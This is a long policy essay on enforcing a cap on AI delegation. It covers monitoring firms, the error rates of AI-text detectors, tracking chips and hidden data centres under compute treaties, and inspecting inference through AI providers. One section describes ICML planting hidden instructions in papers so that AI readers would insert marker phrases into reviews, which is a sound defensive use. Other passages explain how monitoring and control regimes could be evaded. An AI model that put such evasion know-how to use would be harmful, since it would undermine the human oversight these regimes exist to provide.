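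Enforcement has also been unequal across races and places. Black and white Americans report using marijuana at similar rates, but police have long arrested Black people for possession at several times the rate of white people. NORML's *60 Percent of All Marijuana Arrests Nationwide Occurred in These Ten States* (2026) reports that marijuana possession accounted for over 62% of Louisiana's drug arrests in 2025, while other states have legalised the drug. The 1931 commission saw similar variation in alcohol enforcement and called it "virtual local option". Enforcement of a cap on AI delegation could be equally uneven if it relied on national or local authorities.

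### Do bans favour potent products?

Critics of prohibition often cite an "iron law" that bans push a market towards compact, potent products. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling something illegal. Spirits contain six or seven times as much alcohol as beer, so a smuggler can hide the same amount of alcohol in a much smaller load.

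Prices during Prohibition fit the theory. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by 270%, so the price of beer relative to spirits more than doubled. The Cato Institute also says that people drank more spirits than before the ban, but this is less certain because any figure for illegal consumption is an estimate.

Wine fits the theory less well. The law let people make "non-intoxicating" fruit juice at home and left juries to decide what that meant, so in practice home winemakers had little to fear. Companies ran elaborate sales campaigns for the ingredients. Wine is bulky and much weaker than whisky, but families who made their own did not have to smuggle it. The evidence from modern drugs is also mixed. Fentanyl is far stronger than heroin and easy to post, as the theory predicts, but cannabis has also grown stronger where shops sell it legally.

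There is better support for the claim that people switch to whatever is hardest for enforcers to detect, and that potency helps when they have to hide or transport the goods. If inspectors watched only large data centres, firms would have a reason to run smaller models on their own machines. If inspectors counted automated tasks, the parts manufacturer could have people approve routine orders again and let its AI choose the main supplier for the next five years. The manufacturer would then give up more control even though it delegated fewer decisions.

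### How far the analogy holds

AI delegation also has willing participants, but more people have a reason to report it. The manufacturer's former buyers know what replaced them, and a competitor that is losing orders may suspect it. An enforcer could therefore expect more tip-offs than Prohibition agents got from drinkers. The Klan's record is a reason not to let volunteers do more than report.

The private gain from evasion is also similar, but firms compete with each other. A firm that obeys the limits could lose business to one that evades them, while a teetotaller lost nothing when a neighbour drank, so evasion could spread faster among firms than it did among drinkers.

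On the other hand, firms delegate mainly to save money, so a large enough expected penalty should deter them more readily than it would a drinker. They also have accounts, premises and a reputation to lose. Firms that comply would benefit from enforcement against their rivals and might lobby for it. Such lobbying would help address the lack of public support in many large cities, which the commission considered a basic weakness of Prohibition.

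The analogy is weakest on supply. Anyone with sugar or grapes could make alcohol, and the commission concluded that the federal government could not practicably stop home production by itself. Only a few companies make the most capable AI systems, which gives enforcers a chokepoint that Prohibition agents lacked, although downloaded models are roughly equivalent to home-made wine.

Prohibition also shows the risk of relying on licensed suppliers. Factories needed industrial alcohol, so the government issued permits for it, and by 1926 alcohol diverted from this legal trade had become the main source of bootleg liquor. Politicians pressed officials to grant permits or leave them in force. AI companies would likewise supply a model that can serve both permitted and forbidden uses, and a licence would not show how much a customer delegated. One proposal in 1931 was to let inspectors use dealers'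 records to trace alcohol to its final user, similar to a modern know-your-customer check.

Digital records would make that tracing much easier. Agents needed months of listening to build the Olmstead case, while an AI provider may already hold a record of every request a firm has made. The privacy problem that Brandeis described would grow, because those records would also contain trade secrets, job applications and personal messages from people who had broken no rule.

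Several lessons from Prohibition seem to hold despite these differences. A government should recruit and train its inspectors before the limit takes effect, and judge them by the size of the violators they stop, since counting cases rewards them for pursuing small firms. It should also expect any surveillance powers it creates to outlast the limit. Good compliance in the first year would be weak evidence that the limit will hold, because bootleggers needed a year or two to get organised.

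Partial success would help less with AI than it did with alcohol. Late in Prohibition, Americans were still drinking perhaps a third less than before it, which probably saved lives. Suppose a cap similarly held AI delegation to 65% of what it would otherwise have been. If uncapped delegation doubled every two years, capped delegation would reach the level where uncapped delegation started in about 15 months.

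## Monitoring firms and users directly

An inspector who visits the parts manufacturer will find a purchasing department, a manager and a steady flow of orders. To learn whether an AI agent makes the decisions, the inspector needs evidence from inside the firm. Each main kind of evidence also has an innocent explanation, and collecting it exposes something private.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Innocent explanation | Private information exposed |
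|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Software drafted an order and the manager approved it in two seconds | The manager had studied the supplier the day before | Prices, suppliers, applicants' files, each employee's pace of work |
| Staffing and output records | Six buyers became one while orders doubled | The firm hired a purchasing contractor | Pay, absences, dismissals |
| Network traffic | Constant traffic to an AI provider, even at night | A translation tool that the limit allows | Websites that staff visit, including medical and union sites |
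| Interviews | The manager can't explain why the firm chose a supplier | Poor memory, or nerves | Grievances, opinions of colleagues |

Activity logs are the best evidence of what a firm has delegated to AI, but the firm keeps them and could alter them. Network traffic is weaker evidence, because encryption usually hides its content and a model running on the firm's own machines may produce none. Interviews are slow, but a manager would struggle to explain five recent purchasing decisions in detail if an AI had made them.

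Some kinds of evidence also give the enforcer more power than others. Tax authorities already hold most staffing records, so using them adds little to what a government knows. A central archive of activity logs would show its holder what every firm pays, whom it buys from and whom it turned down for a job. Officials could sell that information or use it against a firm that had annoyed the government.

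### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block at the end of the month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for four working days before the ban and four after it. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with that of users in Austria, France and Spain, which removes the effects of anything that influenced all four countries alike.

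Italian users' overall output did not change significantly. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. The chance that a user resolved a reported problem on a given day fell by about a third, from a very low starting level.

Other estimates of the same ban's effects differ. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), covered about 8,000 users and found that software releases fell by around half for two business days, but only among users who listed an organisation. The larger study replaces that estimate. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. All of these estimates are weak evidence of how much a ban would disrupt programmers' work now that they rely on AI far more heavily.

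The evidence on evasion is more useful. In an earlier version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs, services that can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban and faded over the next three days. This pattern is consistent with people quickly finding a way around the block, though searches don't prove that they used VPNs.

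The authority had blocked one product while its competitors stayed available, and it threatened to penalise OpenAI but not users. Identity checks by AI companies might have slowed the evasion. Kreitmeir and Raschky also point out that many organisations forbid VPNs on their own devices and networks, so people may have evaded the block mostly outside work. Firms with reputations to protect are probably easier to deter than programmers at home.

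### Employees who break their employers' rules

Surveys put the share of workers who use AI without permission anywhere from about 10% to 71%. *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 British workers surveyed had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (HCAMag) reports that up to a third of 6,000 employees surveyed by Lenovo used AI without oversight from their IT department. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies in which 66% had used AI at work while believing that company policy forbade it, although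 Janke is inconsistent about whether the figure covers all workers or only those who use AI. The highest figure, 71%, comes from an earlier Microsoft report that Claims Journal also mentions.

Much of this spread probably comes from the wording of the survey questions. An "unapproved" tool may be one that the employer has neither approved nor banned, and Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved. Some of the companies behind these surveys also sell software for managing the use of unapproved tools. Deloitte's question is closest to asking about deliberate rule-breaking, and since people tend to under-report their own misconduct, its figure of one in ten is more likely too low than too high.

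Employers punish unapproved AI use unevenly. In the survey that Fortune covers, 78% of executives wanted to discipline it, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy. Janke reports that 48% of those who broke the rules faced formal consequences, and that 81% of workers thought their company applied its rules differently to leaders. Line managers, whom an inspector would normally call as witnesses, are often complicit. The Journal of Accountancy describes a survey in which 57% of workers who had shared possibly sensitive data with unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about the tools and supported their use.

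An employer owns the network, can search work devices and can dismiss people. One British police force dismissed a staff member who had got round its blocks on AI sites. But an employment lawyer told Claims Journal that employers often lack evidence when staff use their own phones. A government inspector would start with less access than the employer has.

This matters less for a delegation cap than it might seem, because inspectors are more likely to find large delegations than small ones, and the large ones do more to displace human influence. A clerk can use AI on a phone to draft an email, but a firm can't hand over its purchasing that way, because the agent needs a contract, access to the accounts and authority to pay.

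### Two bans on AI writing

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI research conference, this year enforced a ban on AI use in reviewing, but only for reviewers who had accepted it. Reviewers could instead choose a policy that allowed limited AI help. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that each paper contained a hidden instruction telling any AI system that read it to put two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

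The organisers caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, or about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher, because the 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the violators. This also punished any innocent co-authors.

A person checked every flag, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation in the whole exercise at 1 in 10,000. They thanked the reviewers who had admitted the violation but did not say how many disputed it. They acknowledged that the method might catch only the most careless users, so nobody knows how many others broke the rule.

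A master's programme at an American university had a similar rule. Applicants signed a statement that they had not used generative AI, but the programme did not systematically check. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran a commercial detector over nearly 7,500 applications and found that 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI. The detector flagged virtually no essays from the years before ChatGPT, so false positives can't explain much of that figure.

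Some of these applicants were penalised anyway. In the two previous cycles, those who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable applicants, apparently because staff marked down essays that looked machine-written. Staff were poor judges of this. Of the essays they suspected in a test, the detector classed about a third as human work. The programme had therefore punished people on suspicion, without telling them or giving them a chance to reply. A weakly enforced cap on delegation could produce similar penalties if officials or customers acted on their suspicions.

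### How reliable are AI-text detectors?

Detectors look for wording patterns typical of AI, and their quality varies greatly. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers wrote before ChatGPT was in wide use. Depending on the detector, between 0% and 100% of these human texts were wrongly flagged.

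Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary documents either. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector to a 1% false positive rate on test data. On web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, but it missed about 29% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark.

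The best detectors are thus much better than their reputation, which rests partly on a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) cautions that this result may not apply to current systems. However, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) finds that even detectors designed to avoid false positives produce many under some other definitions of AI-generated text.

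The main difficulty in capping delegation is defining it. A recruiter who interviews an applicant, decides to reject them and asks an AI to write the letter has delegated only the writing, but a detector of AI-written text would flag the letter. The detector would find nothing if an AI rejected the applicant and the recruiter wrote the letter. Purchase orders contain too little prose for a detector to test.

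### Why most accusations could be false

Suppose a limit covers one million firms, and 2% of them violate it. A test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of compliant firms. It flags 19,000 of the 20,000 violators, but also 19,600 of the 980,000 compliant firms. More than half of the accusations are false, despite the low error rates, because compliant firms outnumber violators 49 to 1.

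The general rule uses odds:

odds of violation after a flag = odds before × (share of violators flagged ÷ share of compliant firms flagged)

In this case the odds that a firm is violating start at 1 to 49, and a flag multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, which brings them to just under even. Accusations become less reliable as compliance improves. If only 0.2% of firms were violating, the same test would be wrong about 91% of the firms it flagged.

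A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first, and the enforcer accuses only firms that fail both.

| | Violators flagged | Compliant firms flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 19,000 | 19,600 | 51% |
| Two independent tests | 18,050 | 392 | 2% |
| Two tests, where half the false flags recur | 18,050 | 9,800 | 35% |

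Two detectors sometimes wrongly flag human writing almost independently of each other. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors that work in different ways on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But the detectors tended to miss the same AI-written texts, so a second test is less useful for finding violators the first one missed.

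False positives for firms are more likely to coincide. If the manufacturer had hired a purchasing contractor, its staffing records would show few buyers and its activity logs few human decisions. Both tests would flag it for the same innocent reason, and an interview or a look at the contract would clear it faster than another statistical test.

The enforcer can limit the intrusion on privacy by first screening payroll and tax records that the state already holds, perhaps with automated fraud detection. It then needs to open the activity logs of only the 38,600 firms it flags, which is under 4% of the total. It should investigate flagged firms further before fining any of them.

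The enforcer may not need to catch 95% of violators, since removing one in eleven a year could stop their share of output from growing. A stricter test that caught 20% of violators and wrongly flagged one compliant firm in 2,000 would find 4,000 violators and flag 490 innocent firms, so about 11% of the flagged firms would be innocent. ICML made a similar choice when it used a method that misses many violators but almost never flags an innocent reviewer. Accepting missed violators to avoid false accusations seems a better model for a delegation cap than trying to catch everyone.

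### What dense surveillance cost East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly one informer for every 90 inhabitants by the late 1980s. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) studied how this affected the places with the most informers. Simply comparing these places with others could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled.

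Lichter and colleagues therefore compared areas on either side of administrative borders, which should have been similar except that different Stasi offices covered them. They also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method, to isolate the differences in informer numbers that came from the Stasi's own organisation and not from local conditions.

People in areas with more informers had persistently lower trust in others and in institutions after reunification. The 2019 version of the study also reports lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment in these areas, and describes the economic effects as substantial and long-lasting. The Stasi's budget would not have included any of these harms.

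The Stasi's surveillance is only loosely comparable to business inspections. Its informers reported on friends and colleagues to a dictatorship that imprisoned its critics, and the study's results can't be used to separate the harm of being watched from the fear of what might follow. Logging purchase orders probably damages trust much less. Recruiting employees to report on each other, for instance through whistleblower rewards, is closer to what the Stasi did. An enforcer that relies on most firms to comply willingly has a particular reason to avoid methods that reduce trust in institutions.

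### Unions as monitors

Employees can also watch for automation openly, on their own behalf. The International Longshoremen's Association represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts. Its 2018–2024 master contract with port employers banned fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that operated without human interaction. The contract allowed semi-automated equipment only with an agreement on staffing.

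In June 2024 the union called off talks on a new contract, saying that an automated gate at the port of Mobile, Alabama, was processing trucks without its members. The operator, APM Terminals, said it was complying with the existing contract. After a three-day strike that October, mainly over pay and automation, the two sides reached a new agreement that kept the ban on full automation.

The union did not need access to the operator's private records, because its members worked at the ports and knew which jobs were theirs. It could also impose a penalty by striking, without waiting for a regulator. Because a union mostly sees its own members' workplaces, this kind of monitoring does not let any central body observe the whole economy. However, the dispute over the gate was about what counted as automation, and having members on site did not settle that question.

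Unions cover only about a tenth of American workers, and around 6% in the private sector. They exist to protect their members, so a union might reasonably accept automation in return for higher pay or generous severance, even if the public would lose influence. Governments could extend the approach to firms without unions through elected works councils. In Germany, these councils can already bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess the introduction of AI. Councils would need to act early, because once the manufacturer has replaced five of its six buyers, only one person in the department is left to report it.

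## Finding and monitoring the computers

No enforcer could put an observer in every office, but every AI system has to run on chips. The best AI chips are expensive and easy to count, and unlike alcohol, they can't be made at home. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost anyone who owns that many acquired them deliberately. The chips also come from very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines for the most advanced designs.

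In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide hardware enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They reviewed eight proposals and found that these focus mostly on the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Inspectors at a declared data centre can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and have the operator declare what the chips are doing. They can then rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can cut the power, though this would also stop all the lawful work at the site. With these tools, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could monitor declared data centres however low the legal threshold falls, although the cost would rise with the number of sites.

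*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. States could start using the last three with little preparation, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology for the others. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more optimistically that inspectors who work alongside lab and data-centre staff could make it extremely hard to hide an unapproved training run. That seems plausible for a company that has to admit inspectors, but less so for a government that has prepared for their visit.

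The checks would have to be precise. One proposal bans training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 10,000 H100s can perform in about 1.2 days. To rule out a single banned run there in a 30-day month, inspectors would have to account for about 96% of the site's computing time. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same run takes under three hours, so they would have to account for 99.6%.

Limiting the connections between chips might avoid some of this accounting. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables can make training impractical while still allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any customer's data.

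### Tracking new chips

Because production is so concentrated, inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. States would refuse to ship chips outside the system and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today. If less advanced chips were enough for dangerous training, someone might build a secret factory, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Because China's chip industry is growing, the system would depend on Chinese cooperation as well as on TSMC and ASML.

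Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together over a network. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) recommends limits on selling chips to small buyers, who would be offered remote access to large data centres instead. This would make chips much easier to count, but leave more businesses dependent on a few cloud companies that could cut them off.

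### Finding hidden chips

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. But it has traced only 15% of all the chips to specific sites. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, 1% of them could complete a banned 10²⁴ FLOP run in just over a day.

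The size of a site largely determines whether anyone can find it from outside.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Appearance | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Satellites find most such sites |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower, as signals fade |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low from outside |

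Cooling equipment is the main sign of a hidden data centre. The chips for a 10 MW site fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower would make that building stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. In one test, software that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 is based on a single analysis.

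Electricity records have the same weakness. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to investigate individually, although smelters and paper mills can look similar. But millions of American businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 H100-equivalents. Suppose 100 hidden sites of that size sit among a million ordinary customers, and a test flags every hidden site and 1% of the ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to search about 10,100 premises, and 99% of them would be businesses that had nothing to do with AI, such as cold stores and supermarkets.

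These estimates all assume that nobody is trying to hide. An operator with enough money, particularly a state, could weaken most of the outward signs, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The best remaining evidence would probably come from people, since a large site needs builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. A site with 100 chips may need only a handful of staff, which leaves fewer people who might reveal it.

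### The fullest worked proposal

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a complete draft treaty with commentary. They want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities, because they think it could cause human extinction. The treaty's main purpose is not to limit delegation, but the draft shows in unusual detail what hardware enforcement would involve.

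The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance, and the developer must let inspectors examine all the code and data. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen of these chips would take about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned level. People would still own their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

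Governments would search for existing chips, starting with the largest clusters. They would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The two-year deadline is hard to reconcile with the treaty text, which gives each state only 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Governments' search methods would include compulsory reporting, sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, payments for surrendered chips and sting operations against smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

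The draft also restricts research, since better algorithms would let people train more capable models with less computing power. States would ban work that makes general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into more efficient AI chips and into training models across scattered sites. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and monitor their workplaces, and auditors would work inside some high-risk organisations.

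The burden of monitoring people depends on whom states decide to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that attendance at the leading conferences is about 70,000, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing 5,000 people regularly is feasible. Extending the system much further would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and small groups working on unfamiliar methods might still escape notice. Scher and colleagues accept that their measures could enable authoritarian abuse, but they think the current AI race carries a greater risk of it.

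### How the thresholds compare

Other proposals set different thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible initial ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the thresholds in *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The table converts limits on processing speed into H100-equivalents.

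| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 |

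The highest ban threshold, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest, 10²⁴. A site with 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest in just over a day but would need about three years to reach the highest. A higher threshold requires far less surveillance because fewer sites could break it, but it is safe only if models below it stay harmless. Nobody knows where the danger begins, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a threshold low enough to cover some models already released, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

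### Why the thresholds have to fall

Any fixed threshold weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest convening experts regularly to revise it. The experts could lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance on broad tests while using less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a training run lasts the same length of time, the number of chips it needs falls at the same rate:

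chips needed after *t* years = chips needed today ÷ 3ᵗ

A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in 2.1 years and 100 in 4.2 years. Inspectors would then be looking for shipping containers instead of large industrial sites. Newer chips make the search even harder because they fit the same computing power into less space and use less electricity.

The threefold rate may be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, but it relies on a study from 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by comparing models within two families. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a weighted average of 60 and a median of 16, and its author expects about 20 over the next year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a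 best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10,000 chips to 1,000 | From 10,000 chips to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

These estimates differ so much partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and because a model can improve on a test without improving as much at real work. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower progress under a treaty. It attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more when developers use more compute. If so, a small hidden site would benefit less than the headline rates imply. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so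 the results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better training data, including data that stronger models generate. In one early case, a smaller model kept 97% of a larger one's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A research ban might slow the invention of new algorithms but do little to prevent gains from better data, because strong models to learn from already exist. Anyone designing a regime should probably plan for the compute needed to fall tenfold a year rather than threefold. At the tenfold rate, 100 chips could do the work of 10,000 after about two years.

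### Delegation happens after training

None of these training limits would stop the parts manufacturer from handing its purchasing to an AI agent. Scher and colleagues deliberately allow people to keep using existing models, which preserves the benefits of AI and makes the treaty easier to accept. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues don't think it is feasible to stop people from using those.

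Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory. The manufacturer could therefore run one of these models on a cluster within the draft's limit for unmonitored hardware, and no inspector would have to know about it.

States could limit the total amount of delegation by restricting the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues' proposal would already allow a cap on yearly chip production, although the cap is meant to stop states from stockpiling. Unlike every other method of capping delegation, this would not require anyone to read a firm's messages, which is a large advantage. But a shortage of chips would affect a hospital's diagnostic system as much as the manufacturer's purchasing agent, and the richest users would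 outbid the rest. Counting chips by their processing speed would also understate how much work they can do. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

A more selective limit would mean monitoring inference, which Scher and colleagues say would require "more invasive measures". They avoided the problem partly because AI systems in August 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially, a judgement that is now more than a year old. Baker and colleagues also leave most small-scale use out of their plan, which covers thousands of chips running for several months. Checking smaller uses would mean intruding on smaller clusters and perhaps home computers, and small violations would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

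Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring how people use a model requires knowing about every running copy and ensuring that each has the required oversight. The most promising way to keep track of every copy is to keep the model inside a few secure data centres from the start. Once someone has copied it elsewhere, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. If the model can run on consumer hardware, Scher and Thiergart think that supervising all of that hardware is probably infeasible. Scher and colleagues add that monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

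Barnett describes monitoring inference on known chips either by checking that they run only approved models or by looking for prohibited work. Checking for approved models would do little to enforce a cap on delegation, because the same approved model can suggest three suppliers to a manager or choose one and place the order. An enforcer would need to know what the model did and for whom.

For the manufacturer, this means recording at least which model ran, who used it, what instructions and documents it received, what it produced, and which actions it took, such as sending an order or a payment. Those records would be as sensitive as the firm's own activity logs. Software at the data centre, perhaps running on chips designed to protect privacy, could examine the records and report only suspected violations. But Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be hard to verify that the software is running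 properly.

Even a complete record from the data centre might not settle whether anyone broke a limit on delegation. If a manufacturer's AI agent recommended a supplier, the record would show the recommendation and the order that followed, but not whether the manager read the recommendation. The manager approves the order in the manufacturer's own software, so an inspector would still need the manufacturer's activity logs. The companies that sell AI over the internet often already hold the rest of the record.

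## Enforcing through AI and cloud providers

The parts manufacturer rents its AI purchasing agent from a company that knows who pays the bill and can switch the agent off. A government could therefore regulate that company without inspecting the manufacturer's offices. The law would require AI and cloud companies to identify their customers, refuse certain uses, keep records and cut off violators. Inspectors would monitor perhaps a few hundred of these suppliers, which would in turn monitor millions of users.

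Before opening an account for the manufacturer, the provider would run a know-your-customer check, asking for the company's registration, its owners and what it wanted an agent to do. Automatic filters would then refuse forbidden requests, such as an instruction to choose a supplier and pay it without anyone's approval. The provider would keep a record of everything else for a fixed period in case an inspector asked for it, and would close the account if it found a breach.

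### What each supplier can see

Several companies often stand between a model and the office that uses it.

| Supplier | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Instructions, documents, answers, actions the agent requests | Who approved the result, or what other companies' models did |
| Vendor of business software | The customer's workflow, including each click on "approve" | Whether the person who clicked had read anything |
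| Cloud company renting out chips | Who rents them, how many and for how long | What the customer's own model is doing |

The manufacturer probably bought its agent from a vendor of purchasing software, which pays a model company for each request, so the model company may never have heard of the manufacturer. The vendor knows more, because it can time the manager's clicks. An effective law would therefore have to cover software vendors as well as the few companies that make the best models, and there would be many more suppliers to inspect.

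A firm could also mislead its providers by falsely telling its agent that a person will review every recommendation. Or it could use one company's model to rank suppliers and another's to write the orders, so that neither provider sees the whole delegation. Providers could easily catch a firm that openly runs its purchasing through one account, but they would probably miss one that planned its evasion.

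### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either version, inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the requirement covered its own foreign employees.

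The order took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both versions for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a particular company to get a licence because foreign military intelligence might get hold of a product. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that officials feared military intelligence use of the models by China, Russia or other countries of concern. An export-control expert told Reuters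 that the department had never before used its power to impose interim controls under the 2018 act.

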